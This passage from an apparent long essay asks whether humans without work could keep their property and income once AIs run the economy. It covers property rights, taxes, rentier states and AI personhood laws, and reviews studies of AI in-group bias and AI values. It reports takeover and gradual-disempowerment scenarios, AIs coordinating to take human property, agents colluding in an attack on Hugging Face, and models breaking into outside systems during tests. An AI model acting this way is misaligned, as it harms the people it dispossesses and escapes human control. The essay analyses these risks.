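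That kind of protection failed the Cherokee. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would need far less land, and to give up most of the rest of their land in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. They had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 they won a Supreme Court ruling against Georgia's claim to govern their territory. The army still forced most of them to move west in 1838.

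Assadi argues that this was irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. The precedent did harm the United States, but in its dealings with other Native Americans. White farmers in Ohio did not stop investing for fear that their land would be taken next. Although the Cherokee had joined much of the American system, settlers still clearly distinguished Cherokee land from their own.

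Assadi calls Jefferson's plan economically rational but does not call it just. AIs might likewise take part of what humans own and leave the rest. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them, but he regards this as very different from extinction. A partial seizure might also alarm other AIs less, especially if it resembled a tax, so their concern about the precedent would be less likely to prevent it.

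### AIs that coordinate better than humans

Property law exists partly because people cannot be sure what others will do. AIs that could be sure of one another's behavior might not need it, or might easily exclude humans from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty. If that proves hard, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or two of them could supervise the building of a third that both trust. Humans could not join such deals because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

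Assadi doubts that coordination will become so easy. Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal, because each may have to hide its true strength and neither can bind its future self. AIs could share their code, but neural networks are opaque even to the AIs built on them. If the parties jointly built an enforcer, which he calls a "treaty bot", one of them might hide a back door in it, and a less capable AI might be unable to check the bot at all.

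His reply works better against perfect coordination among AIs than against the limited coordination they would need to take human property. They would only have to agree on one exception to property law and trust one another to stop there. An AI that could verify that other AIs still intended to respect AI property would have little reason to fear that taking human property would set a precedent. Nobody can yet read a large model's intentions reliably, so this remains speculation about future AIs.

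Assadi also argues that a large gap in sophistication need not prevent two parties from respecting each other's property. A man who sells ice cream on the beach could not explain Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon does not take his ice cream. Filan wondered whether humans might be more like ants, which people do not trade with. Assadi replied with the writer Katja Grace's argument that people do not trade with ants mainly because they cannot communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if someone could explain the job and the pay. Humans understand ownership, so AIs could include them in a system of property rights even if humans could not understand more advanced arrangements.

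The ice cream seller also has protection that Assadi's comparison leaves out. A government stronger than Amazon would punish the company for robbing him, and Amazon does not run that government. In an economy where AIs did nearly all the work, they might run the police and the courts as well.

Filan compared humans who expect powerful AIs to a middling AI that expects stronger successors. These humans have power over pigs, but expect AIs to be more powerful than they are. If fear of setting a precedent kept the strong from exploiting the weak, these people should stop eating pigs to set a better example. Filan guessed that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority.

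Assadi replied that animals follow no rule against killing, so people who kill them break no mutual arrangement. He also said that most people have never considered that AIs might one day copy their conduct, while AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are coming. He added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Diet is a poor test of how AIs would treat property, but it shows that people can foresee stronger successors and still not change how they treat the weak.

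### A single AI has no one to fear

A single AI stronger than all others combined would have no reason to worry about precedent. In the formula, q would be zero and the AI would always gain from robbery. Assadi accepts this and says property rights cannot solve the problem, but he argues that such an AI is unlikely to appear.

The usual story of its rise is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software, and the improved software makes further improvements faster. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement adds enough research capacity to bring the next one sooner, and slows down if r is below 1.

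Assadi thought there was perhaps an even chance that r was above 1 in recent AI research. But that research also benefited from growing supplies of chips and data, and an explosion would happen too quickly for anyone to build many more chips. The AI would also have to generate its own data, which is possible for chess but not for geography. In January 2026, he therefore put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

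Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question whether one AI would come to dominate, but they think several AIs might also end up as one, either by building a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals or by finding a way to merge their minds and avoid wasteful competition. The precedent argument works only if many separate AIs remain, so a slow and competitive start would not be enough if they later combined.

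Yudkowsky also scorns the idea that superintelligent AIs would care about human title deeds. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares it to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. He and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require its human residents to obey decisions that the mice make by running over a board. Almost anyone would predict that this arrangement would end, though nobody could say when.

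This is a good answer to people who assume that legal ownership will simply continue. Assadi, however, claims that AIs would care about deeds only as long as they would lose more than they gained by ignoring them. The residents of the mouse city could dispossess the mice without fearing for their own homes, since no resident would expect to be classed as a mouse. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on how clearly AIs would distinguish humans from themselves.

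### Why trade would not protect idle humans

Salib and Goldstein also want to give AIs property rights, but they expect trade to keep the peace. They describe humans and misaligned AIs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A contract not to attack would not help, because nobody would be left to sue an AI that broke it by destroying humanity.

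They also doubt that simple protections for AIs, such as a right not to be switched off, would end the conflict. These rights would benefit AIs but leave humans worse off for as long as humans honoured them. AIs would therefore expect humans to abandon the rights eventually, and would attack first.

Ordinary contracts work better because both sides gain. In the article's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 units of benefit if both keep a bargain. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods also gets 5. Each expects the other to cheat, so there is no sale and both get only 1. If a court can make a cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both do better by keeping the bargain. Over billions of such exchanges, future trade would become worth more than anything either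 side could seize today.

This assumes that humans have something valuable to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour may keep its value longer than many people expect, because people might stay better than AIs at a few tasks and would keep a comparative advantage in others. But comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, and it does not help people who don't work at all.

A person who doesn't work can still trade what she owns, for instance by renting out a field. But an AI that seized the field could grow the same crop without paying rent, while an AI that killed a plumber would lose his future repairs. Trade therefore gives AIs a much stronger reason to spare the plumber than to respect the landowner's property rights.

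Salib and Goldstein's doubts about costly rights also apply to the landlady. To respect her title, AIs would have to transfer money to her every year as rent. She would have reason to doubt that they would keep paying, just as AIs would doubt a human promise never to switch them off. Assadi notes that his proposal does not assume AIs want to hire humans. It can therefore cover her, but only if the AIs that want her field believe that taking it would endanger their own property.

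## Would humans keep enough political power to protect their income?

A woman who rents out a field can hope that AIs won't seize it for fear of the precedent. That fear would not protect her neighbour's state benefit, because a legislature can cut it legally. The landowner also needs a friendly government, since a high enough tax could take most of her rent. Both incomes therefore depend on who controls the state.

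### Paying tax because the alternatives are worse

Patel thinks high earners in the United States support the old because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse for them than paying taxes, and that AIs might support humans for the same reason. His estimate that these earners give about a fifth of their income to the old looks high. Smetters (2026) calculates in *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age* that people aged 65 and over received $2.7 trillion in fiscal year 2025, or 38.6 percent of all federal spending. A single person with a salary of $150,000 paid about $25,000 in federal income tax and $11,500 in payroll tax that year. If 38.6 percent of those taxes went to the old, she gave them about 9 percent of her salary.

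Her payroll tax and her employer's matching payment together equal about 15 percent of her salary, and they mostly fund Social Security and Medicare. If all of that counts as money for the old, adding the part of her income tax that goes to retirees brings the total close to a fifth. Patel's argument works with either a fifth or 9 percent, because few people would voluntarily give even 9 percent of their pay to strangers.

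He accepts that taxpayers would leave or rebel if the rate were 99 percent or if the law barred them from working, and he wants governments to avoid such extremes with AIs too. He also thinks humans will start in a strong bargaining position because they own the computers, factories and power stations. AI firms that lease these from humans should outgrow any that try to build a separate civilisation in the desert.

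That advantage limits how much the country can tax. Suppose an AI firm can earn 100 units a year in a country that taxes it, or 70 in a tax haven with worse suppliers. The firm will accept a tax of up to 30 percent before it moves. If the haven improves until the firm could earn 95 there, the limit falls to 5 percent. Humans might still receive more than before, since 5 percent of the firm's earnings would be 50 units rather than 30 if those earnings had grown tenfold. But once the haven is just as good, the firm has no reason to pay any tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that capital moves abroad far more easily than workers do, so taxing it may require countries to cooperate.

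A reader of Patel's post raised a more basic objection. Companies obey the law because the state is stronger than they are, and a company that could break the law with little consequence would do so. An American doctor who stops paying tax will eventually face a court and possibly prison. If AIs ran the tax office, the courts and the police, an AI firm that stopped paying might face no penalty.

Human taxpayers also expect to retire one day, which gives them a motive to support retirees that AIs would lack. Smetters, much as Browning did, attributes the large share going to retirees to the votes of middle-aged workers, who side with the old because they will soon collect benefits themselves. This works because "we grow older, not younger". A working AI would resemble a young taxpayer who never reaches middle age, so if AIs could vote, few would ever come to side with retirees.

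### Why governments need their citizens

Another reader told Patel that groups which lose their economic power have rarely kept their political power, citing European aristocracies. Britain's aristocracy fits this pattern. Falling farm prices reduced landowners' rents from the 1870s. In 1909 the House of Lords, where landowners were strong, rejected a budget that contained new land taxes, and two years later Parliament took away its power to block such budgets. Still, the decline took generations, and many families kept their estates throughout. The aristocrats also lost to other people who had gained the vote, whereas humans would begin the AI era as the entire electorate.

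Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how humans could lose power even if they remained the only voters. Human influence would shrink step by step, without a revolt, as AIs replaced people in work, government and culture. They observe that states have always needed their people. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers to tax and motivated soldiers to fight. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

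AI could remove these reasons one at a time. Once AI firms produce most of the output, they also pay most of the taxes, and a government loses little if its citizens are badly educated or unhappy. Automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders, and a government can use automated surveillance to stop a protest before it grows. AIs that draft and interpret the laws replace officials who might have bent a rule for someone in trouble. Elections could continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring the results.

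A state benefit may make this worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people live on money the government collects from AI firms, they lose their economic leverage over the government, which gains leverage over them. For example, a government that needs a nurse's taxes has to worry about her going on strike. If it instead supports her with a basic income, it can threaten to stop her payments.

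This argument is about incentives, but governments do not follow incentives alone. They already support many people who will never again work, pay much tax or fight. Dictatorships have spent about as much on pensions as democracies, which suggests that public support for the old does not depend only on elections. But every government that has paid pensions has also needed the pensioners' children to work and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the closest example of a government that doesn't need its people is a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes.

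### The Gulf monarchies

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population. Foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work and cannot vote in national elections. Most citizens with jobs work for the government, and they pay no personal income tax. In Kuwait, citizens make up about a third of the population, and most citizens with jobs also work for the government.

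Citizens of these countries have little political power, as the theory of rentier states predicts. Kuwait long had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, including many women who had gained it through marriage. Kuwait reserves many benefits for citizens, so people who lose their citizenship can also lose income.

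Gulf governments' generous payments to their citizens are harder to explain with this theory. The payments have continued for decades, even when oil prices fell, although these governments need little of their citizens' labour and almost none of their taxes. The Gulf also counts against the claim that a group must do the work to remain dominant.

Part of the explanation is that members of the ruling families usually head the interior and defence ministries, and citizens hold most senior commands. Qatar and the Emirates introduced compulsory military service for male citizens in the 2010s, so these states still want their citizens as soldiers. The interior ministries also control residence permits, which for most workers depend on a job with a local employer. A foreigner who organises a strike can lose his job and soon be sent home. Kuwait used this power on a large scale after the Iraqi occupation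 of 1990–91, during which the Palestinian leadership had sided with Iraq. About 400,000 Palestinians had lived in Kuwait before the invasion. The government kept out most of those who had fled and forced out most of the rest.

Foreigners do fill many of the lower ranks, and this has sometimes hurt citizens. When large numbers of Bahrainis protested for political reform in 2011, the monarchy suppressed them with a police force that included many recruits from Pakistan and other countries, and with help from Saudi and Emirati forces. A recruit with no family in Bahrain had less reason to hold back than a local officer, and an AI might have no reason to. In medieval Egypt, the sultans relied on an army of foreign slave soldiers, the Mamluks, who killed the sultan in 1250 and then ruled the country for more than 250 years.

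Human citizens could probably live like Qataris as long as humans commanded the security forces and could replace an AI that disobeyed. But foreign workers have never controlled a Gulf state's police and army and kept paying its idle citizens. Gulf governments also collect most of their revenue from oil fields, which cannot move to a country with lower taxes.

### Could AIs get the vote?

No country lets AIs vote, and some American states are trying to rule out AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that ban AI personhood, declare that AIs are not conscious or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood, according to AGORA's summary, *Utah HB 249 (Utah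 Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September 2026 (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Some of these bills would also block the property rights that Assadi wants AIs to have. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would bar AIs from owning property or holding corporate office. The bills' sponsors have mostly talked about religion, child safety and companies that might blame software for accidents, and less about AIs outvoting people. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes the laws for having no expiry date. They are ordinary statutes, though, so a later legislature could repeal them.

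Legal personhood would not by itself give AIs the vote. A corporation is a legal person that can own land and go to court, but it normally cannot vote. One exception is in Fenwick Island, a Delaware beach town with about 400 residents. In 2008 the town changed its charter to let companies, trusts and partnerships that own property there vote. WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* reports that these entities cast 109 votes in the 2024 town election, about a quarter of the total.

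The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and in May 2026 a judge dismissed the case. He upheld the rule under the principle of "one person/entity, one vote", though according to Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?*, he acknowledged that it might conjure up visions of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, running a small town. The ACLU of Delaware appealed to the state's Supreme Court in June. Four other towns in the state have similar rules, according to Spotlight Delaware.

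Humans presumably still decide how these companies vote, but that could change if AIs ran them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would manage. It could hold property and sign contracts in its own name. If an A-corp bought a cottage in a town like Fenwick Island, its AI manager might end up deciding how the company votes in town council elections, even though no legislature had given AIs the vote.

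Fenwick Island has only about 800 properties, which limits how many companies can vote there. A law that gave every AI a vote would set no such limit, because anyone with enough hardware could run a million more copies before election day. Even counting the voters would be difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household AI that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that makes eighteen agents or one. A legislature could allow one vote per company, but people can register new companies cheaply too.

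*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how human voters might give AIs full rights out of sympathy and convenience. In its story, people befriend robots that listen patiently and keep secrets, and many come to see them as a slave race. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AIs, which govern well. Some countries then give AIs full rights, including the right to stand for office, and humans become a minority of voters. When solar panels and machinery replace farmland, people protest, but they have too few votes to stop it, and most of them starve. Humans make the decisive choice early, while they still have a majority and the AIs seem to be doing a good job. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid and doesn't estimate its probability.

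### Winning over human voters

AIs could also gain political power without being able to vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AIs which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. A minister could reject the advice, but she might need another AI to find its flaws. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms to spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

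Such firms could shrink recipients' share of the economy without persuading anyone to abolish benefits. Growiec and colleagues predict that owners of capital would lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the economy. Suppose a basic income starts at 20 percent of average income. If average income grows tenfold while the benefit doubles, the benefit falls to 4 percent of the average. Recipients can still buy twice as much as before, provided that prices do not rise, so many might see no reason to protest. But they would have lost most of their share of what the economy produces, and with it much of their ability to pay for their own lobbyists.

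If nearly everyone lived on benefits, there would be no large group of human workers who wanted to cut them, an advantage that today's pensioners lack. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that voters would also be more willing to tax the rich. Many people tolerate large fortunes today because they think capitalism drives growth, but they may be less tolerant of "immortal unemployed plutocrats" whose AIs do all the work. The essay considers it quite likely that democratic governments would then tax wealth heavily enough to eventually bring about equality.

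That forecast assumes the government can still enforce its decisions. The essay recommends finding out whether AI companies instruct their models to side with the company or with the government when the two conflict. If the AIs that keep a firm's accounts and guard its data centres side with the firm, the government may be unable to collect a wealth tax even if a large majority supports it.

### Taxes that humans could not pay

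A legislature can tax people out of their homes, so those who live on their own property are also exposed to politics, though they may feel safer than people on benefits. In an online discussion of property rights with the writer Roko, a sceptic asked what would happen if AIs were radical Georgists. Georgists want to tax the rental value of land, whatever the owner does with it. The sceptic's flat could hold several hundred server racks, so its land might be worth so much to AIs that he could not pay the tax.

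Suppose a woman's house stands on a plot that an AI firm would rent for $50,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the bare plot is worth $1 million. The legislature then starts taxing land at 80 percent of its rental value, which is $40,000 a year for her plot. A buyer would keep only $10,000 a year, so the plot's price falls by four-fifths, to $200,000, although nobody has seized it. If the woman also owns $300,000 in shares that pay 5 percent, her income is $15,000, too little to pay the tax. If she sells the plot and invests the money at the same rate, her income rises to $25,000, but renting a similar plot costs $50,000 a year.

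Roko answered that people can benefit from growth without producing anything. They can hold index funds or gold, whose value should rise with the economy, while land taxes would ideally rise more slowly unless land became especially scarce. This would protect people with large portfolios, but not the woman in the example, whose shares would have to pay almost three times as much to cover the tax. Land could also become that scarce if AIs wanted ever more sites for data centres.

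The sceptic replied that a world of 8 billion useless humans and 8 trillion working AIs would not keep such a friendly tax system, because AIs would gain by voting for taxes that drove humans to extinction. Roko objected that others could then do the same to those AIs. He argued that groups do not always take whatever they can, citing the Amish, who have survived among more powerful neighbours. He thought strong property rights last where nobody knows who will be powerful next, and where owners dislike risk or gain from investment and trade. The sceptic asked how much risk aversion and trade this would require, but the exchange did not settle the question.

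Roko again replies with the precedent argument, which is weaker against a tax than against a seizure. A decree that humans may own nothing singles out one group, so some AIs might wonder which group will be next. A land tax applies to every owner, including AI firms, but their sites would earn enough to cover it, and if AIs controlled the budget, they could spend the revenue on things they wanted.

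The same tax could also make humans rich. Economists have long liked land taxes because owners cannot hide land or move it abroad, and Growiec and colleagues list them among the ways to pay for a basic income. If humans occupied a tenth of all land by value and received all the revenue, they would on average get back ten times what they paid. Land taxes may not raise much at first, since natural resources earn less than 5 percent of all income today. Whether a land tax supports humans or ruins them depends mostly on who decides how to spend the revenue.

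### What plans for redistribution assume

Growiec and colleagues surveyed the main proposals for sharing out the income of an AI economy. In their model, output requires physical capital and thinking, and either humans or AIs can do the thinking. Once AIs can do all the thinking, software becomes abundant, computers and robots become the bottleneck, and almost all income goes to their owners. This affects how well each proposal would work.

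| Policy | Prospects once AIs can do all essential work |
|---|---|
| Tax on the use of AI software | Raises less and less, because software's share of income shrinks towards zero |
| Tax on capital, paid out as a basic income | Works if the benefit keeps pace with capital income, but owners may move their capital abroad |
| Auctioned permits to build computers and robots | Similar to a capital tax but harder to evade, because firms pay before they build |
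| Tax on consumption | May fail if AIs use much of the output for purposes other than human consumption |
| Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital income | Spreads ownership as well as income, and keeps pace with growth automatically |

Universal basic capital would replace some transfers with income from assets people own, which might be harder to cut. Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would soon concentrate again. But the state would have to create the accounts and write their rules, and Argentina, Hungary and Poland later took over pension accounts they had set up this way.

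All these policies also need a government that acts for humans. Growiec and colleagues explicitly assume in their policy analysis that humanity avoids an AI takeover. If AIs seized all physical capital, they write, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant". They also consider a milder case in which AIs respect human property but own a growing share of the machines. They observe that the human population has no more access to income that goes to independent AIs than to income that goes to foreigners.

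Taxes could return some of the AIs' capital income to humans, but only if the government could make AIs pay. Suppose capital earns 100 units a year, with 90 going to AIs and 10 to humans. A 20 percent tax on capital income raises 20 units, 18 of them from AIs. If humans receive all the revenue, their total income rises from 10 units to 28. If AIs win an exemption or move their capital where the government can't tax it, the tax raises only 2 units, all from humans. Total human income is then back to 10 units, and humans without assets depend on the 2 units of revenue.

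Arbel and colleagues also rely on human control. They answer the objection that A-corps would gradually disempower humanity by saying that governments could tax the companies' assets and redistribute the money. They add that these taxes might reduce output less than taxes on people do, since AIs may not care about leisure. They expect humans to keep the power to vote and regulate, and to use it to ban AIs from critical sectors or to limit the size of companies that have not yet earned trust. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that humans would keep this power. They argue that human votes have counted partly because governments needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Human ownership of A-corps would add some protection, since an owner could take the profits or wind the company up. But if the AIs in charge refused, she would need a court order and someone willing to enforce it.

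## Would AIs care about humans or share their norms?

If no court will help an owner, she depends on the goodwill of whoever has power over her. Retirees can count on some goodwill because they have relatives among the workers and share most of the workers' norms. AIs might come to care about humans in a similar way, or at least learn human norms about how to treat people.

### What do the strong owe the weak?

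In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were far weaker in body and mind, too weak ever to resist or to make anyone regret mistreating them. Hume thought common humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing. In his words, "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

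This follows from Hume's view of what property is for. He thought people respect one another's property because they all benefit from doing so, and that they would stop in a shipwreck or a famine, when it no longer helped them. A rule that protected the weak creatures' property would never help their masters, who would give up things they wanted and get nothing back. Humans would be in the same position as these creatures unless AIs had a selfish reason to include them, which the precedent argument is meant to provide.

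Goodwill matters most to idle humans who can neither fight nor offer anything, because they have only the kindness of others to rely on. A plumber whom nobody likes still gets paid, because his customers need their pipes fixed.

Kindness is also different from respect for property. People who love their dogs feed them and pay for the vet, and many countries punish cruelty to animals, but dogs don't own property. Kind AIs might similarly give a woman food and medicine while taking the field she rents out. She would lose her owned income and live on something closer to transferred income, and AIs would decide the amount.

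Hume's examples suggest that even gentle treatment is uncertain. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted Europeans to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He was more hopeful about women. Men in many countries denied women property and, when united, were strong enough to keep doing so, but he thought women could usually break that unity through their personal influence over men.

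Affection from AIs would not guarantee that humans kept their property rights. Under English common law, a wife's money and movable goods generally became her husband's, and Parliament did not fully change this until 1882. Wives were denied property rights for centuries even though they lived with the people who held power, shared their language and religion, and raised children with them.

### Law or values?

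Hanson has long argued that good law matters more than shared values. His 2009 comparison with moving to another country was partly a reply to a workshop where most of the about two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values.

Hanson granted that values have some effect. A newcomer who likes hiking may crowd your favourite trail, while one who shares your taste in food may attract more restaurants you like. Newcomers could also vote to overturn the law, or revolt if they were very unhappy. But he expected most differences in values to matter little where people settle disputes by law and get what they want through trade.

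Katja Grace replied that it depends on what sharing values means. If two people both love chocolate, each wants it for himself, and their shared taste helps neither of them. An AI that wanted *you* to have chocolate would be far more useful. She compared what you gain from trading with the world economy with what you would gain if its "most heartfelt wish" were to please you. Her point applies especially to people who do not work, since someone with little to sell gains little from trade.

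Even so, Grace agreed with Hanson that law should get more attention than values. Outsiders can check whether an AI obeys a simple rule much more easily than whether it has good values. Governments regulate companies this way. A paint company may pollute a river to cut its costs, so the law restricts what it can do instead of trying to make it care about clean water. Grace made an exception for an AI that would soon control everything, because its values might then matter more than any rule.

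The exception may also apply to many AIs that jointly run the courts and police. They could enforce the law against one another, but humans could not enforce it against them. Their interests and values would determine whether they obeyed it when dealing with humans.

Hanson also doubts that AIs will have very alien values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds two reasons for this in Hanson's writing. Developers will make AIs that think and act roughly like people to fit jobs designed for people, and legal and social incentives will restrain AIs as they restrain humans. Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not argued enough for either. An AI can learn to do a bank clerk's job politely and honestly without caring about the customers. The incentives that stop a clerk from robbing customers may also not work on AIs that hold most of the physical power.

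Hanson also replies that future humans would have values that seem strange to us, just as ours might have horrified the ancient Greeks. Carlsmith answers that this, if true, is a reason to worry about future humans too. Hanson's point does not make unfamiliar AI values any safer. It also does little to support the retiree analogy, because pensioners depend on people only a few decades younger who grew up in much the same society.

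### Human relatives and human texts

A newly scanned em would remember its mother and might want to protect her savings. But Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. If each of those people had a hundred relatives and close friends, those ems would have personal ties to fewer than 100,000 people, or less than one in 80,000 of the people alive today.

Those ties would also fade quickly. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through a century in about five weeks, so later copies might remember their mother only as someone they knew long ago. An em could slow down to talk to her, but a one-hour conversation at her speed would take up more than a month of its working time.

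AIs that learn from human text have no human relatives, but they do learn human languages, laws, moral ideas and prejudices from it. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". The completions favoured "us" and disparaged other groups for nearly all the models that had not been further trained to respond to users, and for some that had. An AI could therefore learn loyalty to "us" from human writing without learning that "us" includes humans.

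Human norms are also divided over idle owners. Many writers defend widows who live on their savings, but many others attack landlords who collect rent without working. People are more willing to share with someone who is in need through no fault of their own, and most pension systems reward past work. An AI that fully absorbed these norms might support a retired nurse but see no reason to keep paying rent to a healthy heir who had never worked.

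### Do AIs favour other AIs?

Some evidence suggests that language models favour the work of other models. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) paired a human-written description with a model-written one for each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models chose which item to recommend, seeing each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever text comes first. Thirteen human research assistants judged some of the same pairs without knowing who had written what.

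| Item | Writer of the AI text | Models chose the AI text | Humans chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89 percent | 36 percent |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78 percent | 61 percent |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70 percent | 58 percent |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66 percent | 29 percent |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60 percent | 49 percent |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56 percent | 57 percent |

The models clearly favored AI-written text more than the assistants did, except for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI buyers could gradually push human sellers out of the economy. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al.* that experts had typically written the human texts for the products and papers, so poor writing is unlikely to explain the results for those two categories.

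But nobody told the models who had written each text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, notes that the models may have been responding to the style of the texts rather than to AI authorship. If so, a human could avoid the bias by having an AI write her advertisement.

A later analysis makes group loyalty look less likely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) used 21,828 choices from the experiment to test whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to rule out a preference of much more than four points. The models mostly liked the same texts, whichever model had written them.

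Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested group loyalty more directly. They divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had each agent choose one of 13 ways to split points between two others. The more one recipient got, the less the other did. Agents favoured members of their own group. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, they stopped favouring their own group and chose splits near the middle.

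This is encouraging, since a line between AIs and humans might have been expected to make the favouritism worse. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly. But the norm was fragile, and favouritism could return when agents doubted that the others were human. Such doubts could be common if humans hired AIs to manage their money, because an AI tenant might deal only with its human landlady's software. The agents also gave away points they could not have kept, so the experiment did not test whether they would sacrifice anything for humans.

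Newer models sometimes make sacrifices for one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five recent models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Kimi families, in seven realistic work settings. In one, an agent had reserved just enough computing time to meet its deadline when another agent arrived that could not start work unless the first gave up its place. Grok was the most willing to do so, although it almost never comforted agents in distress. Claude, by contrast, offered comfort more readily than material help. It was also more considerate when helping required less sacrifice.

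Cassel and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini treated agents from their own model family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged over the settings, these differences reached 13 percentage points. This suggests, as Hanson and his defenders expect, that future AIs might divide by family instead of uniting against humans. But the study did not compare how the models treated AIs with how they treated humans. Cassel and colleagues also caution that behaviour which looks like concern for another agent may have a different cause.

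Solidarity between AIs can harm outsiders. In 2026, AI agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, which found that agents had joined in out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some agents gave up points on their own tasks to test techniques for the others. Such loyalty could help AIs act together against human owners, even if none of them disliked humans.

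### How do models weigh human interests?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the values behind models' choices. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and the models had to reply "A" or "B". The pairs were drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped, then gave each outcome a score, choosing the scores that best fitted the answers.

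They used the same method to calculate exchange rates. If a model rates ten years of healthy life for one person as highly as one year for another, it values the second person's year ten times as much. By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. It also valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

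These figures are weak evidence of how a model would treat a real person. A model that must answer with one letter can't rate two lives as equally valuable in a single answer, though swapping the options helps to reveal indifference. GPT-4o is also an old model. But the scores still carry some information, because the most capable models' answers rarely contradicted each other. On open questions, the largest models chose the option with their highest score more than 60 percent of the time.

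In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. More reassuringly, they found that more capable models generally disliked gaining power by force but did not mind gaining it by other means. An AI with these preferences might refuse to join a violent seizure of human land and still support a tax that had the same effect.

Another test is how AIs treat animals, which cannot resist and rarely have anyone to speak for them. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten leading models acted as agents for users who did not mention animal welfare. The option that best matched each request involved harm to animals. An agent choosing at random would have avoided harm about 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well, and the other nine did worse. GPT-5.5 avoided harm only 19 percent of the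 time.

The agents were choosing what best fitted the request, probably without any hostility to animals. But idle humans could suffer in the same way if an AI's client never mentioned them. An AI looking for the best site for a data centre might choose a village if nobody had told it to consider the villagers.

### Do models respect other people's property?

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models entered outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and the models could reach real systems.

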